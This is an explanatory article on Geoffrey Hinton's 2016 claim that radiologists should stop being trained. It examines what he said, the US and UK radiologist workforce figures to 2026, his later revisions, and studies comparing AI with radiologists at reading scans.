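# Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that "people should stop training radiologists now"

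## What Hinton said in Toronto in October 2016

In October 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists were in short supply when the ten years ended in October 2026, and Hinton now says he was much too early. Doctors, economists and AI researchers still quote the remark when they argue about which jobs AI will replace.

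Radiologists are doctors who specialise in medical imaging. They interpret X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound images and report what they show to the doctor treating the patient. They also advise other doctors, supervise examinations and, in some cases, perform image-guided procedures. Deep learning is a way of training neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple connected units. To train a network to spot tumours, engineers run thousands of labelled scans through it instead of writing rules, and a training procedure slightly adjusts the strength of the connections after each wrong answer. The network's performance depends heavily on how many examples it has had, and Hinton based his argument on that fact.

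### The conference and the panel

By 2016 Hinton was an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and had split his time between the university and Google since 2013. His laboratory had applied deep learning to speech recognition in 2009 and to recognising objects in photographs in 2012, according to the University of Toronto's *Machine learning and the market for intelligence*. He received a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024.

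The Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for young science and technology companies, hosted the conference, "Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence", which was in its second year. Ajay Agrawal, a professor of management, had founded the lab in 2012 at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. About 600 people came, including company heads, investors, researchers, journalists and a federal minister, according to the university's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016). The lab gave an award to Hinton and two other pioneers of machine learning, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, and the audience gave them a standing ovation.

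Hinton made his remark on a panel about the research frontier, moderated by the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson. The other speakers were Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal; Richard Sutton, of the University of Alberta, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward; and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a former doctoral student of Hinton's who had just joined Apple. *Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov Panel Summary* (Zhang, 2016), written for the AI news site Synced, is the fullest account by someone who attended. Jurvetson asked the panel which problems the field needed to solve in the next five years, so Hinton's figure of five years may have come partly from the question. Later, when Jurvetson pressed Salakhutdinov for a date by which machines would converse naturally, Bengio joked that serious scientists don't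 give timelines.

Hinton made the remark on 27 October 2016. The Creative Destruction Lab's write-up and the university's report both give that date, and Jurvetson posted his notes on the panel, *Deep Thinkers on Deep Learning*, the same day. Some accounts put the remark in November. The forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, for example, counts the ten years to November 2026. Counted from the correct date, Hinton's five years end on 27 October 2021 and his ten on 27 October 2026.

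### The wording

The lab filmed the session, and the passage on radiology circulates as a short clip. Hinton said a working radiologist is "like the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff" and has not yet looked down. This transcription comes from *AI*, an article by Fischer and Chamoff (2017) for the trade site DOTmed. In the Road Runner cartoons, the coyote runs off a cliff and hangs in the air until he notices that there is nothing under him.

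"People should stop training radiologists now," Hinton went on. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, reasoning that "it's going to get a lot more experience". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper on AI forecasting, transcribes his next words as "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

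Later writers have altered Hinton's words. Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy*, has "we should stop" instead of "people should stop", and *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI in breast imaging, has "self-evident" instead of "completely obvious". These changes matter little, but Fischer and Chamoff, Wachter and the breast-imaging review all leave out the ten years Hinton also allowed, which matters more. So does *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, a 2022 study that tested an AI system on part of a British radiology examination because Hinton's five years were up. Readers of these versions would think the forecast was for 2021, although Hinton had allowed until 2026.

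### Joke, forecast or hospital lecture

People in the room disagree about the tone. Zhang called the remark a joke Hinton "frequently made", telling students not to become radiologists because the jobs would be gone in five years. The economist Joshua Gans remembers "extraordinary confidence" and no objection from anyone on stage, and he found the argument compelling at the time. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* adds that the video shows Sutton nodding.

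Hinton may well have been both joking and serious. He opened his talk with the line, then claimed in earnest that deep learning, given fast chips and lots of data, would help with any problem that calls for prediction. He had made a similar joke at the first conference, in December 2015, when he said deep learning should transform the property market "to get rid of the parasites that charge five per cent", by which he meant estate agents. In 2016, neither Jurvetson's notes nor the university's report mentioned the radiology line. Both gave Hinton's thoughts on better artificial neurons instead.

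Hinton now remembers a different setting. In June 2026 he told the Big Technology podcast, in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), that he had not thought of the remark as a public statement: "It was just a lecture at a hospital." He is wrong about the widely quoted remark. Zhang and Gans both place it on the conference stage, and the clip carries the lab's name. But if Hinton told the joke as often as Zhang suggests, he may also have told it at a hospital and may be remembering that occasion.

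### What he claimed

The remark combines a capability claim, a timetable and a piece of advice. The capability claim is that deep learning will do better than radiologists. Hinton did not say at which tasks, but his reason, that the network will have more experience, applies only to reading scans. A network can train on more images than any doctor sees in a career, but images cannot teach it to discuss a treatment plan with a surgeon. Hinton also did not say which radiologists he meant. Data Skeptic's *Are radiologists being replaced by AI?*, a 2017 explainer, asked whether the machines would outperform all radiologists at every hospital.

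Hinton's timetable was five years, or possibly ten. His advice to stop training radiologists now doesn't follow from the prediction and timetable alone. Someone could agree that networks would read scans better than radiologists by 2026 and still want new radiologists, because radiologists do other work or because hospitals change slowly. Gans makes much the same distinction between the prediction and the advice, and considers only the prediction to be within Hinton's expertise.

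Many people also concluded that the profession would vanish. Zhang's summary already has the jobs disappearing. Two months later Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, found in the remark a "strong implication" that radiologists "would not have a future". Hinton's transcribed sentences do not go that far, though the coyote image comes close. He applied it to people already working as radiologists, and in the cartoon the coyote is certain to fall once it realizes where it is. His line about having plenty of radiologists suggests otherwise, since it assumes that the existing ones will be needed for some years yet. His listeners understandably heard a forecast of vanished jobs, but that was their inference, and a fair test of the forecast has to start from what he said.

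### Why it sounded plausible

Results in image recognition supported the capability claim. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and researchers competed each year to build programs that could name the objects in them. Convolutional neural networks, a type of deep learning suited to images, did so well in the 2012 contest that they came to dominate computer vision, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a 2018 review for radiologists. Programs soon outperformed people at the task. Keith Dreyer, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told his colleagues this a month after Hinton spoke, according to *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016), the Radiological Society of North America's report from its yearly meeting.

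Scans looked like an obvious next step because they were already digital and hospitals had enormous numbers of them. In the late 1980s a radiologist examined 20 to 50 images for a CT or PET scan, but by 2017 a single scan could contain 1,000, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Replace Hospital Radiologists?* Agrawal and colleagues reported that the start-up Enlitic had used deep learning to detect lung nodules and fractures, and that IBM's Watson could identify blood clots in the lungs.

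The weak point was the supply of training data. Networks of this kind learn from labelled scans, and most scans in hospital archives had no usable labels. *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* (Siegel and Schilling, 2017) pointed to one carefully prepared public collection that held about 1,000 cases, with only the lung nodules marked. It also noted that the ImageNet programs worked on single small pictures, typically 256 pixels square, and that no data yet showed they would do as well on the long series of related images in an MRI scan. Bengio had raised a related worry on the Toronto panel, saying that image-recognition models "cheat by picking on surface regularities". For example, greenery in the background makes a program more likely to report a wild animal.

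Radiologists who believed in the technology expected slower progress than Hinton did. Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic thought that deep learning could probably write reports on mammograms and chest X-rays in five years, but that most diagnostic imaging would take 15 to 20, according to RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016), which covers a debate at the same meeting. Hinton's longest estimate was ten years. Erickson's opponent in the debate, Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland Medical Center, thought it "silly" to expect replacement within 20 years.

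### The training arithmetic

Hinton's advice makes sense only because radiologists take so long to train. In the United States, training takes 10 or 11 years after college. A radiology resident writing in The New Republic (2024) lists four years of medical school, a preliminary year of general medicine, four years of radiology residency (supervised hospital training in the specialty), and one or two years of fellowship in a narrower field.

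| Stage | Length | Student entering medical school in autumn 2016 | Medical graduate starting the preliminary year in summer 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical school | 4 years | 2016–2020 | already complete |
| Preliminary year | 1 year | 2020–2021 | 2017–2018 |
| Residency | 4 years | 2021–2025 | 2018–2022 |
| Fellowship | 1–2 years | 2025–2026 or 2027 | 2022–2023 or 2024 |

A student who entered medical school just before the conference would have finished training in the summer of 2026 at the earliest, a few months before Hinton's outer limit. If training took six months, hospitals could keep training radiologists until the machines were clearly better. Because it takes about ten years, new students depend on the demand for radiologists a decade later. On Hinton's timetable that demand would not be there, since software would overtake radiologists at about the time the students finished.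 His "plenty of radiologists" line refers to the doctors who had already qualified and would read the scans in the meantime.

The case is weaker for people who were further along in their training. A graduate who began the preliminary year in 2017 would have finished in 2023 or 2024. That is too late if five years was right, but it leaves two or three years of practice before the ten-year limit. The advice was also risky to follow because training takes so long. If medical schools and hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016 and the forecast had proved too early, they could not have made up the shortage quickly.

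### How the clip spread

Radiologists were worried before they heard of the remark. In September 2016 a radiology journal described machine learning as an "ultimate threat" to the specialty, and by the end of November, according to RSNA, two residents had written to Siegel to ask whether they should quit. CNN reported Hinton's advice to a general audience in July 2017. That September, radiologists at a meeting in New York watched the clip, and Fischer and Chamoff began their report by saying that Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists in the next five years. They presented his inference as his forecast and counted the five years from 2017 instead of 2016.

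The same month, Siegel published his reply to a first-year resident in Portugal who was having second thoughts about radiology. He had received dozens of similar enquiries. He quoted a shorter version of Hinton's remark, which he described as a tweet from October 2016. He called such predictions "absolute nonsense" and advised the resident to stay.

In 2018 The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work* quoted Hinton as saying, "It's quite obvious that we should stop training radiologists." This applies "obvious" to his advice, whereas in the clip he uses the word for his prediction that deep learning will do better than radiologists. Some students seem to have acted on what they read. The resident who wrote in The New Republic was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke, remembers the late 2010s as full of articles announcing the end of radiology, and knows at least a few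 people who chose other careers because of them.

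## The view that he was wrong, and the figures on radiologists' jobs

Doctors who trained in radiology despite Hinton's advice have qualified during a shortage of radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Christoph Herpfer, a University of Virginia economist who studies doctors' labour markets, as saying "the exact opposite of this prediction has happened". *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Stempniak) calls the forecast "far from prescient".

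Their case is strongest against the advice to stop training radiologists. Suppose US hospitals had stopped taking radiology trainees in March 2017, at the next Match, the yearly process that assigns medical graduates to residency posts. Doctors who matched between 2017 and 2020 finished a one-year fellowship between 2023 and 2026. Hospitals were offering about 1,100 diagnostic radiology posts a year at the time, according to APDR's *Matching Plan Committee Notification*, a briefing for the directors of radiology training programmes. Without those four classes, the country would now have up to 4,400 fewer radiologists, more than a tenth of the workforce. It would also have no radiology residents, who read scans while they train and numbered 5,630 in 2024. If hospitals had started taking trainees again in 2026, the first of them would finish residency in 2031.

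### Head count and training posts

The longest US series comes from a study by Ajay Malhotra of Yale and colleagues in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* in August 2026. Using a federal health workforce file, they counted 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of 12%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The population grew too, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

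Training posts grew faster, from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025, but Malhotra said "almost none of that growth has reached patients". Timing explains some of the gap. His count of posts runs to 2025, but his count of practising radiologists stops in 2022, and a doctor who won a post in the 2025 Match will not finish residency until 2030.

Three other sources give figures. Christensen, Parikh and colleagues (2025) counted the radiologists enrolled to treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, in *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*. The American College of Radiology (ACR) gives a growth rate from a study of medical practices, and Herpfer gave Fortune a rounded figure.

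| Who counts as a radiologist | Years | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists in a federal workforce file | 2010–2022 | 34,328 to 38,306 (+12%) | AuntMinnie |
| Radiologists enrolled with Medicare | 2023 | 37,482 | Christensen and colleagues |
| Radiologists in a study of medical practices | 2014–2023 | +17.3% | ACR |
| "Active" radiologists, Herpfer's estimate | last ten years | about +10% | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

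These series can't be meaningfully compared with each other. Subtracting the second row from the first, for example, would wrongly suggest that the United States lost about 800 radiologists between 2022 and 2023.

Hospitals offered 1,478 posts in diagnostic and interventional (image-guided) radiology in the 2026 Match, about 5% more than in 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). That total excludes a few dozen posts for doctors with earlier residency training, which Malhotra's 1,449 includes, so comparing the two understates the rise. But radiology training posts grew by 66% between 2002 and 2025, while posts across all specialties grew by 89%, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*.

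### Pay and vacancies

Radiologists earned about $571,000 on average in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to a Medscape survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. The recruiting site RadBoard listed 7,469 radiology openings in May 2026, and about a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days. About half of employers' searches for radiologists in 2023 ended without a hire, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

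People who think Hinton was wrong most often cite the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Stempniak, citing a New York Times article, reports that its radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400. Mayo also adopted AI on a large scale during that time, and it now runs more than 250 models, mostly in radiology and cardiology. Matthew Callstrom, who chairs the radiology department, formed a team to assess AI because of Hinton's forecast. But a famous hospital can grow by drawing patients and doctors from elsewhere, so Mayo's growth is not a reliable guide to the whole profession. The number of radiologists nationally has grown far more slowly.

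### The shortage in Britain

The United Kingdom is short of radiologists too. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every radiology department in the National Health Service answered, puts the shortfall of consultants (fully qualified specialists) at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts. The number of consultants grew by 3.9% a year between 2020 and 2025, while the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by 5.9%. The country has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, compared with 12.7 in the European Union. The British figure includes doctors still in training and is not comparable with the US figure of 11.5.

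The college measures the shortfall against the number of staff it thinks safe care requires, and it campaigns for more posts. A shortage measured this way does not guarantee that radiologists can find jobs. In 2025, 38% of departments reported a recruitment freeze, twice the share in 2024. One radiologist who qualified in March 2025 told the college that it took until December to find a post because hospitals kept cancelling vacancies for lack of money.

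### The projections to 2055

The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, ACR's research arm, published two projections in February 2025, one for the number of radiologists and one for the number of scans. For the first, Christensen and colleagues used Medicare files from 2014 to 2023 to estimate how many radiologists leave after each length of time in practice. They used Match data to estimate how many join, then projected both to 2055. They expect 47,119 radiologists in 2055, 25.7% more than in 2023, if the number of training posts stays at its 2024 level. If the number of posts keeps growing, they expect an increase of 40.3%.

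Growth depends heavily on how many radiologists quit. With no new posts, it falls to 20.9% if they keep leaving at the higher rates seen since COVID-19 and rises to 29.2% if they leave at pre-pandemic rates, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

*Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Drake and colleagues, 2025) combines imaging rates by age, sex and type of insurance, calculated from 2018 to 2022 insurance claims, with the Census Bureau's population projections. If use per person stays constant, imaging grows by 16.9% to 26.9% by 2055, depending on the type of scan. If recent trends in use per person continue until 2030, the change ranges from a fall of 5.6% to a rise of 45.2%. Population growth accounts for most of the growth in imaging, and ageing accounts for 12% to 27%.

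On these central figures, the numbers of radiologists and scans grow at similar rates, so the institute expects the shortage to last. Several radiologists objected. Ben White, a neuroradiologist in Texas, called 30-year projections "a fool's errand", according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*. He did not believe in a world "where AI changes nothing". Ned Holman, who practises in Alaska, said nobody knows what technologies or laws may come and urged caution in adding training posts, a much milder form of Hinton's advice. Christensen called the criticism "fair" and agreed that the effect of AI is unknown, but defended the projections as a way to gauge the effects of attrition and training posts.

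Stempniak cites the projected 26% growth, along with Mayo's hiring, as a sign that Hinton was wrong. The projection is poor evidence for that, because Christensen and colleagues extended existing patterns without estimating how AI would affect the work, and Hinton predicted that AI would break those patterns.

### Why radiologists are scarce

Several causes of the shortage have little to do with how well AI reads scans. ACR reports that the share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.0% by 2019, before the pandemic, and to 2.5% in 2022. In a workforce of 38,000, an increase of 1.4 percentage points means about 530 more departures a year, nearly half the number of doctors who enter diagnostic radiology training annually. The population is also growing and ageing, and older people have more scans.

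Hospitals cannot easily train replacements. Medicare pays for much of US residency training, and a 1997 law froze that funding, according to Marit Health's *Radiology Shortage AI Was Supposed to Prevent*, a company blog. Medical associations have asked Congress to pay for 2,000 more posts a year for seven years across all specialties, according to the American College of Radiology.

According to a federal projection from December 2025, the United States will have 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038 and 88% of the doctors it needs overall. If radiology will be slightly better staffed than medicine in general, the shortage of radiologists is weak evidence about AI's effect on the field.

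### How the figures bear on Hinton's claims

The head count that reporters often compare with the remark covers 2010 to 2022, and half of that period came before he spoke. The later half mostly reflects earlier decisions, because doctors who entered the Match in 2017 finished residency only in 2022. The series therefore cannot show whether anyone took his advice, though it does show that the radiologists he compared to the coyote did not lose their jobs in large numbers. The pay and vacancy figures are better evidence because they run to 2025 and 2026. If software had replaced much of radiologists' labour by then, employers would hardly be raising pay and leaving posts open for months.

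That counts heavily against any prediction of mass job loss by 2026, and against the advice. Hospitals needed the doctors who began training after 2016, and patients would have waited longer without them. A defender of Hinton could fairly reply that radiology may still be a risky choice for a student, because radiologists practise for about 35 years, by Christensen and colleagues' estimate, and someone who qualified in 2023 might see demand collapse in mid-career. But that does not justify the advice to hospitals, which would have left them short of staff for years before any collapse.

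The figures on employment and pay don't show whether Hinton was right about what AI would be able to do. If a network read every chest X-ray better than any radiologist but hospitals still required a doctor to sign each report, both could be much the same as they are now.

### Whether the remark put students off

Some radiologists think that talk of replacement has worsened the shortage. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Fortune she worries that it may discourage medical students. Marit Health says that "students got scared off", but the decline began before Hinton's remark. By Marit Health's own figures, 3.8% of US medical school seniors applied to radiology in 2015, the lowest share in 25 years. *How Competitive Is the Match for Radiology Residency?*, a study of Match data from 1991 to 2013, found that applicants peaked in 2009 and fell every year after that.

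Students at that time worried about finding work. Diagnostic Imaging's *May Match Be Ever Your Favor* attributes this to the weak job market after the 2009 recession and puts the low point in the 2014–2015 cycle. Diagnostic Imaging's *Are We Training Too Many Radiologists?* describes a recruitment firm that had closed its radiologist search division. Interest then began to recover before Hinton's remark and continued to recover after it. The share of diagnostic programmes that filled all their first-year posts rose from 88.3% in 2014 to 93.4% in 2016 and 100% in 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *New data from Match 2018 underscore radiology's rebound*.

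Surveys from the same period were less encouraging. Christian Park of Penn State, Eliot Siegel and colleagues surveyed 156 US medical students between November 2017 and April 2018. AI made 44% of them less enthusiastic about radiology, according to Ridley's *Are U.S. medical students avoiding radiology due to AI?*. More than half got their information about AI from online articles. Park's team recruited through radiology interest groups, so the students were already interested in the field. Yet diagnostic radiology programmes filled every first-year post in the Match held while the survey was open.

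In a larger US survey of 463 students, 17.7% ranked radiology first, and 21.4% said they would have done so without the influence of AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology*. This is closer to a measure of lost applicants, though it relies on students' guesses about what they would have done without AI.

Almost half of the students in *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* were less likely to consider radiology because of AI, compared with about 28% in *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence in radiology*. However, competition for UK radiology training posts rose from about four applicants per post in 2013 to 11 in 2025, according to the Royal College of Radiologists, and hospitals filled at least 99% of the posts every year.

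The clearest fall in US applicants began seven years after the remark. The table covers the main group of diagnostic radiology posts, which start after a preliminary year. The figures for posts and for all specialties come from *Advance Data Tables for the 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026), published by NRMP, which runs the Match. The earlier applicant figures come from Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025).

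| Match year | Applicants to these posts | Posts offered | Posts filled | Applicants in all specialties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,014 | 1,006 | 1,006 | 42,952 |
| 2024 | 1,880 | 1,017 | 1,016 | 44,853 |
| 2025 | 1,759 | 1,057 | 1,042 | 47,208 |
| 2026 | 1,741 | 1,083 | 1,066 | 48,050 |

The number of applicants fell 14% in radiology while rising 12% across medicine as a whole, so a general decline cannot be the reason. Francis Deng, a radiologist at Johns Hopkins who studies the Match, offered two explanations in 2025. The first was that weaker candidates may have stopped applying after 2023, when only about 67% of applicants got a post. The second was that students were unsure how AI would affect the specialty, and newer models that handle both images and text had increased their uncertainty. If AI is part of the cause, the timing fits those models better than Hinton's 2016 remark,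 although the clip of it was still circulating.

None of these figures can isolate the effect of Hinton's remark, because students heard similar forecasts from other people and application totals depend on pay, job prospects and the odds of success as well as fear of AI. To measure that effect, a researcher would need to compare students who had heard the remark with similar students who had not, and follow both groups to their final choices.

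Even if the remark turned some students away, other applicants took nearly all the places. Only 33 of the posts in the table went unfilled in the main Match from 2023 to 2026, and Deng thought the few programmes with gaps in 2025 had probably filled them within the week.

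## Hinton's view that he was too early, and how well AI now reads scans

Hinton still believes that AI will read scans better than radiologists. Since 2023 he has pushed his predicted date later, narrowed the claim and admitted that he misunderstood the job.

### His comments from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Hinton predicted that deep learning would match radiologists within another 10 or 15 years, according to The New Republic. That moved the latest date he had predicted from 2026 to 2038. The resident who wrote the article complained that such predictions "can always be updated", however often they fail.

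Hinton told Steve Lohr of the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most images and to improve both speed and accuracy.

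His fullest account is the June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He called the forecast "a bad prediction", mainly because health care is elastic, so cheaper reading leads to more scans, and because he knew too little about radiologists. He had based his idea of the profession on a former student, a qualified doctor who had written a physics PhD with him, "didn't particularly like people" and took a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. Hinton agreed that he had been "way early". He still thinks AI will end up reading nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted in "a few very tricky cases" and otherwise doing things like discussing treatments with people. He gave no date, and he did not know whether there would be more radiologists or fewer.

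In September, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) presented Hinton as admitting that his job predictions were wrong. Hinton had admitted in June that he was wrong about radiologists' jobs, but he had kept his forecast about scans and even strengthened it. In 2025 he had described a radiologist and a program working together, which is a different future from one in which AI reads nearly everything. The first may lead to the second, though he has not said so.

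Hinton also remembers his prediction as stronger than it was. In June he said he had predicted that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore". In 2016 he claimed only that deep learning would do better than radiologists, and he allowed up to ten years for that.

The qualification "image analysis only" fits Hinton's claim about what AI could do, but it does not justify his advice to stop training radiologists, because most radiologists, unlike his former student, do other work besides reading scans.

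### What "better" means

Researchers usually score a reader of scans on sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the reader correctly flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the reader correctly clears.

Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 50 of them have a tumour. A program flags 45 of the 50 (90% sensitivity) and clears 855 of the 950 healthy people (90% specificity). A radiologist finds 40 of the tumours (80% sensitivity) and clears 931 of the healthy people (98% specificity). The program catches five more tumours, but it sends 95 healthy people for further tests, compared with 19 for the radiologist. Which is better depends on how dangerous the tumour is and how unpleasant the tests are.

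Comparisons of AI with radiologists often give mixed results. In one study of X-rays, AI-generated reports had higher sensitivity than radiologists' reports for abnormalities that needed referral (81.2% against 59.4%) but lower specificity (81% against 93.6%), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. Most of the radiologists surveyed did not think the AI reports were reliable enough to replace their own.

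Most programs give each scan a score, and a hospital can choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which covers every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gives 1.

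### The five-year date: October 2021

The best-known early result in Hinton's favour came from *CheXNet*, a paper that Pranav Rajpurkar, Andrew Ng and colleagues at Stanford University published in November 2017. They trained a 121-layer network of the same name on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, then compared it with four radiologists at spotting pneumonia on 420 images. The network scored 0.435 on F1, a measure that combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of positive findings that are correct. The radiologists averaged 0.387.

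The result was much narrower than the headlines about it. It covered one disease, pneumonia, and the radiologists worked without the patient's history or earlier scans. The team also had no independent record of who had the disease, so it scored each reader by agreement with the others.

A broader test came soon after Hinton's five years ran out. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* reports how a commercial program did on ten mock versions of the examination's X-ray reading test. The program averaged 79.5% accuracy and passed two of the ten, even though the researchers left out the kinds of image it could not interpret. Radiologists who had recently passed the real examination averaged 84.8%. The tests used plain X-rays, which are much simpler than CT or MRI scans. Hinton's claim about AI's capability was therefore wrong at the five-year mark,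 except for a few narrow tasks.

### Radiologists working with AI

Hinton's 2025 forecast assumes that a radiologist with AI reads scans better than a radiologist alone. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper that opens with Hinton's 2016 remark. They had about 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays and varied whether each one also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither.

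The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, though showing them clinical history did. Confident predictions made the radiologists more accurate, and uncertain ones made them less accurate. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both.

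That supports the claim about AI's capability for the findings tested, and it fits Hinton's 2026 forecast better than his 2025 one. But the radiologists were using an unfamiliar tool in an experiment, and a hospital could organize their work with AI differently.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden has tested one such design. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that procedure or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

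Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings for the AI group. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers. These are found between screenings and include tumours that the earlier screening missed.

They published those results in The Lancet in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

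In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) calls more accurate image interpretation AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far and cites randomised trials as proof. The MASAI trial is strong evidence for that view, though it covers one country and one AI product. It shows that software can take over most second readings in breast screening. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the trial did not test how well the software would do alone.

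### One model for 146 abdominal conditions

The broadest direct comparison appeared in *Science* on 18 September 2026, five weeks before Hinton's ten years ended. DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, and a hospital of Zhejiang University built a model called DAMO RADAR, which checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions in 18 organs. It learned from scans paired with doctors' reports, so nobody had to outline each tumour by hand. It first locates each organ, then links that part of the image to the report's description of it.

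RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 on nearly 40,000 real examinations, according to The Paper's *First expert-level general medical imaging AI appears in Science* (2026), a Chinese news report. The researchers also had 26 radiologists from 14 institutions read the scans of 300 patients. On average, RADAR performed better than all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 senior ones, while the other three senior radiologists did slightly better than RADAR. Radiologists also benefited from RADAR's help, unlike those in Agarwal's experiment. With its prompts, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7% per case.

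Two months later, a Tokyo team tested RADAR on a different task in *How Well Do Generalist CT Foundation Models Differentiate Liver Tumors?* (Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026). RADAR had to classify liver tumours as one of four types, using scans of 517 patients from a Beijing hospital that had not supplied its training data. Its highest-scoring type was correct for 54.4% of patients. Always answering "metastasis", the most common type, would have been correct for 42%. RADAR classified 129 of the 421 malignant tumours as haemangioma, which is benign. In clinical use, that mistake could delay cancer treatment.

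The cause seems to be that RADAR gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each condition and never compares one diagnosis with another. Yamagishi and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its internal image features, using all four scans taken as the contrast dye moved through the liver. Accuracy rose to 79.9%, and the classifier labelled only five malignant tumours as benign. RADAR had evidently learned most of what it needed, but its standard output did not use it. The team did not test radiologists on the same scans, so the study does not show whether they would do better or worse.

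### Results on other scans

AI has also beaten doctors at some narrower cancer tasks. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported that a model called Grape, built by Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a cancer hospital in Zhejiang, found stomach cancer on CT scans with a sensitivity of 85.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, well ahead of radiologists. Doctors normally diagnose stomach cancer with an endoscope, so Grape did better at a task radiologists are seldom asked to do.

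The table gives results from a meta-analysis of pancreatic imaging, *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis*; a study of chest CT scans from 102 patients, *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*; and a systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*.

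| Task | AI | Doctors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis | Sensitivity 88%, specificity 88% | Clinicians: 77%, 80% | *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* |
| Lung nodules on routine chest CT | Sensitivity 80.2–89.2%; 5.28–7.97 false alarms per scan | Radiologists: 90.4–94.3%; 1.61–3.56 | *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* |
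| Fractures on X-rays, checked against CT | Sensitivity 82%, specificity 69% | Radiologist: 92%, 88% | *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* |
| Chest X-rays, emergency patients | Sensitivity 64.4% | Expert radiologist: 83.9%; emergency physicians: 49.2% | *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* |
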